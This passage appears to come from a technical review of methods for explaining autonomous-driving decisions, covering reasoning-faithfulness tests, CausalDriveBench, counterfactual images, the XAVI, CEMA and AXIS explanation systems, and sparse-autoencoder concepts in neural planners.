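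A written reason can be true even if it has no effect on the planned path. Suppose a model detects a pedestrian, writes that it will slow down for the pedestrian, and plans a slower path from the same visual features. If the sentence is changed to "the path is clear", the planned path may stay the same because the pedestrian is still in the image. The original sentence named the cause correctly, even though the model didn't use that sentence to plan the path. It would also be safer for the model to ignore the false sentence.

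Editing the text therefore has to be combined with editing the scene. Manalu and colleagues also removed the object mentioned in the model's reasoning, ran the model again and compared the new reasoning and path with the originals. If both change, the object influences both, but if only the reasoning changes, it mentions an object that doesn't affect the driving. They conclude from both kinds of test that reasoning and driving are only weakly coupled, and that different models have different shortcomings.

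*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models can identify which parts of a scene matter. It sorts visible objects into active, dormant and distractor groups. At a junction, a green light may be active because the car is driving because of it. A pedestrian by the crossing is dormant because they would affect the car's driving if they stepped out. A parked car off to the side is a distractor. The benchmark uses these labels to build 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red, and 1,000 reference paths for the altered situations.

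The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models that share their language component. Accuracy on the questions was uncorrelated with accuracy on the paths, although with ten driving models, only a strong correlation would have been clear. The altered situations were also described in text while the camera images still showed the original scene. A model that kept to its original path may have relied, for example, on a green light in the images over a red one in the text. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's correct answers about causes as evidence that those causes determine how it drives.

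### Images edited until the decision changes

Removing a named object tests a reason the model has already given. A counterfactual explanation instead starts from the decision and looks for a small change that would have led to a different one. If recolouring a traffic light from red to green turns "stop" into "go", the two images together show which property affected the decision, how it changed and which action resulted.

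Safaei and colleagues search for such changes among the pixels, so the result may not look like a road. Counterfactual images usually come from a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers, called codes, into a realistic picture. Let G be the generator, z the codes for the original scene and f the driving model. The search then has this general form:

```
find z' that minimises
    mismatch(f(G(z')), desired decision) + λ · distance(z', z)
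```

The first term pushes the driving model towards the other decision, and the second keeps the scene close to the original. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe two such systems for driving. STEEX changes the style of a scene but keeps its structure. OCTET can also move objects, because its search includes their positions.

STEEX could recolour the light or darken a van's brake lights, but it couldn't move the van further away. If a model stops for any vehicle within ten metres, STEEX would find either no counterfactual or an odd colour change that happens to make the van hard to detect. OCTET could show the van at twelve metres and the car driving on.

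The search for a counterfactual image ends only when the model's decision has changed, so the edit as a whole is guaranteed to change the decision, but the part a viewer notices may not be responsible. If the edited image has a green light and a slightly paler van with its brake lights off, most people will credit the light. A generator that learned from ordinary traffic may well make both changes together, since green lights and moving vans without brake lights go together in its training data too. Testing each change separately would show which of them affects the decision.

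A decision can also have several counterfactuals. Suppose a model would go if the van were two metres further away, and would also go if the van stayed where it is but its brake lights were off. Both explanations are true, and the search returns the one that is closer to the original scene in the generator's codes. That distance has no particular connection with what a developer or an investigator wants to know.

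Newer studies mostly edit one chosen thing instead of searching. Manalu and colleagues compared three tools for removing objects by asking five people to rate the results. The best tool averaged 4.61 out of 5 and also erased shadows, reflections and glare. The team still had to discard some images, such as those where the red glow of a removed car's tail light remained on its surroundings. A model that responds to brake lights might have stopped for the glow, and the car would have wrongly appeared not to matter.

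A simulator avoids such traces. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses the CARLA simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one concept, then checks whether the model's internal activations differ. A simulator gives much better control over the scene than an image editor, but results on simulated images may not carry over to real ones. A difference in activations also shows only that the model detects the concept, not that the concept affects its driving.

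### Asking a planner why it didn't go straight

A passenger whose car changes lanes may ask why it didn't go straight. Some planners have already evaluated that option, and Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues at Edinburgh (2022) used this to build XAVI, an explanation system described in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*. They applied it to IGP2, a planner whose steps people can inspect. IGP2 estimates where each nearby vehicle is probably going, then simulates many possible futures, trying out manoeuvres in each and scoring them for time, comfort and collisions.

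XAVI turns the record of this search into a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The other vehicles' goals affect their paths, their paths affect which manoeuvres the planner selects, and the manoeuvres affect the rewards and the outcome. To answer the passenger, XAVI computes

```
outcome of going straight  =  p(outcome | go straight)
effects                    =  E[rewards | actual plan] − E[rewards | go straight]
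```

where E stands for the average over the simulations. It then has to decide which behaviour by another vehicle to name as the cause. It looks for the one under which the planner's choices differ least from its choices overall.

Suppose a planner assigns a probability of 0.8 to the vehicle ahead exiting right and 0.2 to it carrying on. The planner changes lanes in 90% of simulations where the vehicle exits and 20% of those where it carries on, or 76% overall. XAVI uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much each case differs from the overall result. The divergence is 0.12 for exiting and 1.05 for carrying on, so XAVI gives the exit, which has the smaller divergence, as the cause. In one of the real examples, XAVI's explanation was that going straight would probably have been slower because the other vehicle was likely to change to the right lane and exit.

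This answer names the alternative action, its effect and another vehicle's behaviour, and comes from the planner's calculations. The text models in this section have a less direct link to the decision. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that they have no formal proof of faithfulness, because the network leaves out some details of the search.

The way XAVI selects causes also has two weaknesses. First, if the planner considers only one path possible for a vehicle, conditioning on that path changes nothing and the measure is zero. XAVI then can't tell whether the vehicle matters, even if that vehicle is certain to brake right in front of the car. The researchers suggest planning again without the vehicle, which would take much more computation. Second, XAVI can cite another vehicle as the cause of an outcome that the car's own route explains. In one of the researchers' examples, XAVI was asked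 about turning left at a junction where the destination was to the right. It answered that the car would not have reached its goal because another vehicle was likely to turn left, although the car would have missed its goal anyway by going the wrong way.

The evaluation covered two simulated scenarios, each with ten random starting conditions. The researchers compared the answers with explanations by IGP2's creators and did not test the answers on users.

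#### Simulating what else could have happened

A later system, CEMA, doesn't need a record of the search. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, require only a model that can simulate how the traffic might continue. To explain a lane change, CEMA takes these steps:

1. Rewind the scene to a moment before the lane change.
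2. Simulate 100 continuations, with different behaviour by the other vehicles. The ego vehicle changes lanes in some and not in others.
3. To find the purpose, compare the average rewards with and without the lane change.
4. To find the mechanism, describe each continuation by features such as "vehicle 1 decelerates", and fit a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from them. The features with the largest weights count as the causes.

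CEMA explained the same lane change on the grounds that changing lanes reduced the time to the goal and that the other vehicle was slower and decelerating.

Step 4 relies on correlation, which is less misleading here than in recorded traffic because the simulation draws the other vehicles' behaviour at random. A vehicle's braking, for example, doesn't automatically coincide with a red light. Some features are harder to interpret, such as "slower than the ego vehicle", which depends partly on the ego vehicle's own speed. The lane change affects that speed, so a large weight may reflect a result of the lane change as well as a cause.

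CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in four scenarios. In an extended version of one scenario, with 20 vehicles and 180 features, it still found the main causes. The researchers had 54 people write explanations and asked another 200 to rate the best of these alongside CEMA's. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. People who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more than those who answered before. Because they had read both human explanations and CEMA's, this comparison can't show which raised their trust.

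In AXIS, a system presented in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses what to simulate. It can add a vehicle, remove one, change how one acts or query what one was doing at a certain time. It drafts an explanation after each simulation, for up to ten rounds, so the interventions that could confirm the explanation are part of producing it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, supported its explanation of a lane change with two simulations. The car stayed in its lane both when the other vehicle didn't merge and when that vehicle wasn't there.

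Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations for correctness from 1 to 5. It also used them to predict which of four goals the vehicle had. It predicted the goal correctly 56% of the time when it was given no explanation.

| Explaining model | Correctness, alone | Correctness, with AXIS | Goal prediction, alone | Goal prediction, with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% |
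| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 50% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 45% | 64% |
| OpenAI reasoning model | 3.59 | 4.23 | 55% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 50% | 50% |

The gains in correctness are probably overstated, because the researchers used AXIS's explanation from whichever round scored best on correctness and preference, whereas each model alone had one attempt. Goal prediction is the fairer comparison because it wasn't used to choose the round, but the sample is small. The percentages are consistent with a total of 22 questions, in which case the rise from 59% to 73% would be three more correct answers. Predictions of the vehicle's next action improved for two models and got worse for three.

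More simulations didn't always help either. In its seventh round, Llama tended to run a simulation unrelated to its earlier ones, usually by removing a vehicle it had not tested, and then based its whole explanation on that result.

These systems all need a way to predict what would happen if something in the scene or the car's plan were different. XAVI needs a planner that searches through alternatives and records the search. CEMA needs a model of how all the vehicles would behave, and AXIS needs a simulator that can override their actions. AXIS could in principle explain a neural network that drives in such a simulator, but for an end-to-end driving model, the simulator would also have to render convincing camera images at every step. If the simulated drivers brake or yield differently from real ones, an explanation that is correct in the simulation may be wrong for real traffic.

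### Concepts inside a planner

Motzkus and Bernhard look for causes inside the network itself. They worked with GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate paths. Just before the scoring, each candidate has an internal state, a list of numbers that combines information about the scene and the path. A single number in this list usually responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that has to rebuild the state x from a small number of active units:

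```
x ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + ... + z_256 d_256     with at most 64 of the z values above zero
```

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. If the separation works, each unit stands for one concept. The researchers name a unit by looking at the scenes that activate it most. Several units in GTRS respond to a car ahead but differ in how sensitive they are to its distance, type and colour. A bright patch on a van does not show whether the model is responding to properties like these.

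The method also shows whether a unit counts for or against a path. In one scene, a unit for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight on. Because the planner scores many candidate paths, the method can also be applied to those it did not choose. The "car ahead" units affected all parts of the chosen path's score, but they had a much stronger influence on the collision scores of paths that would have run into that car. Comparing paths in this way comes close to explaining why a neural planner did not choose an alternative, such as going straight.

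#### What happened when they removed three units

To test whether the units influence the driving, Motzkus and Bernhard set three of them to zero and ran GTRS on a standard set of recorded scenes:

| Measure (higher is better) | All units | Three units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
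| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

Switching off the units made the planner safer and slower, without any retraining. This is strong evidence that at least one of them influences the driving. However, the researchers chose the units for their harmful influence on the scores and did not identify what they represented, so an engineer would know which units to switch off but not what the planner had been responding to.

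They also did not remove three random units for comparison, which would have been useful because the score is sensitive to changes unrelated to concepts. The original planner scored 0.524. Inserting the chosen autoencoder lowered this to 0.496, even though it reproduced more than 99% of the variation in the internal state. A larger autoencoder raised it to 0.552 with no units removed. So the concepts describe a slightly altered planner, and part of the improvement over the original could have come from the alteration alone.

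#### The car ahead and the traffic light

GTRS computes separate scores for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other rules. To find out which units affect which score, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced one unit's value at a time with its average and recorded how the scores changed. One of the "car ahead" units affected the traffic-light score. They suggest that the planner has learned an association, since a car close in front often means a junction or a light. Whether a given path runs a red light depends on the light and the stop line, so the car ahead shouldn't matter.

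This is the red-light problem from the van example, in a real planner. The measured influence is reliable for the scenes tested, but the explanation depends on the unit's name. That name comes from looking at example scenes, and a unit that seems to mean "car ahead" may also respond to the junctions where such cars tend to stop. Another unit in GTRS responds to a car ahead only on certain road layouts. Erasing the car from the image while leaving the light and junction in place would help tell these possibilities apart.

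In iPad, removing the image from the rear camera left the units' activations unchanged. The researchers also found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. They conclude that the model doesn't need the camera to do well on the training data, and that developers should either omit it or train the model so that it has to use the images. Passengers might assume that a car with a rear camera responds to an ambulance approaching from behind, and a heat map over the front image would give them no reason to doubt it.

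#### Why maps of single concepts can deceive

Motzkus and Bernhard also drew relevance maps, which trace one unit's contribution back to the camera image. They warn that these maps may be deceptive. A unit may represent the scene's overall layout, the lighting or the weather, none of which has a specific location in the image, or it may respond to the car's speed. Some units represent "elsewhere" and highlight everything except the object that activates them. In GTRS, the convolutional layers also tend to produce high relevance in the centre of the image, which can hide the real signal. The car ahead is often in the centre too, so this error would be easy to mistake for a sensible explanation.

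The scoring in GTRS also makes explanation difficult, because the traffic-light part gives the highest score whenever there is no violation, even if there is no traffic light. A high score therefore reflects the absence of a violation, which methods that look for strong activations can't detect. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the lowest-scoring scenes and building future planners to score violations directly.

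*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses image edits to check the names given to a sparse autoencoder's units. A detector lists the objects in the front image, a vision-language model proposes one change, and an image editor makes it. The researchers then record how much each unit responds to the edit. A unit named "brake lights" is misnamed if its response doesn't change when the lamps go dark. If it does change, the planner's output for the edited image shows whether the car would still have stopped.
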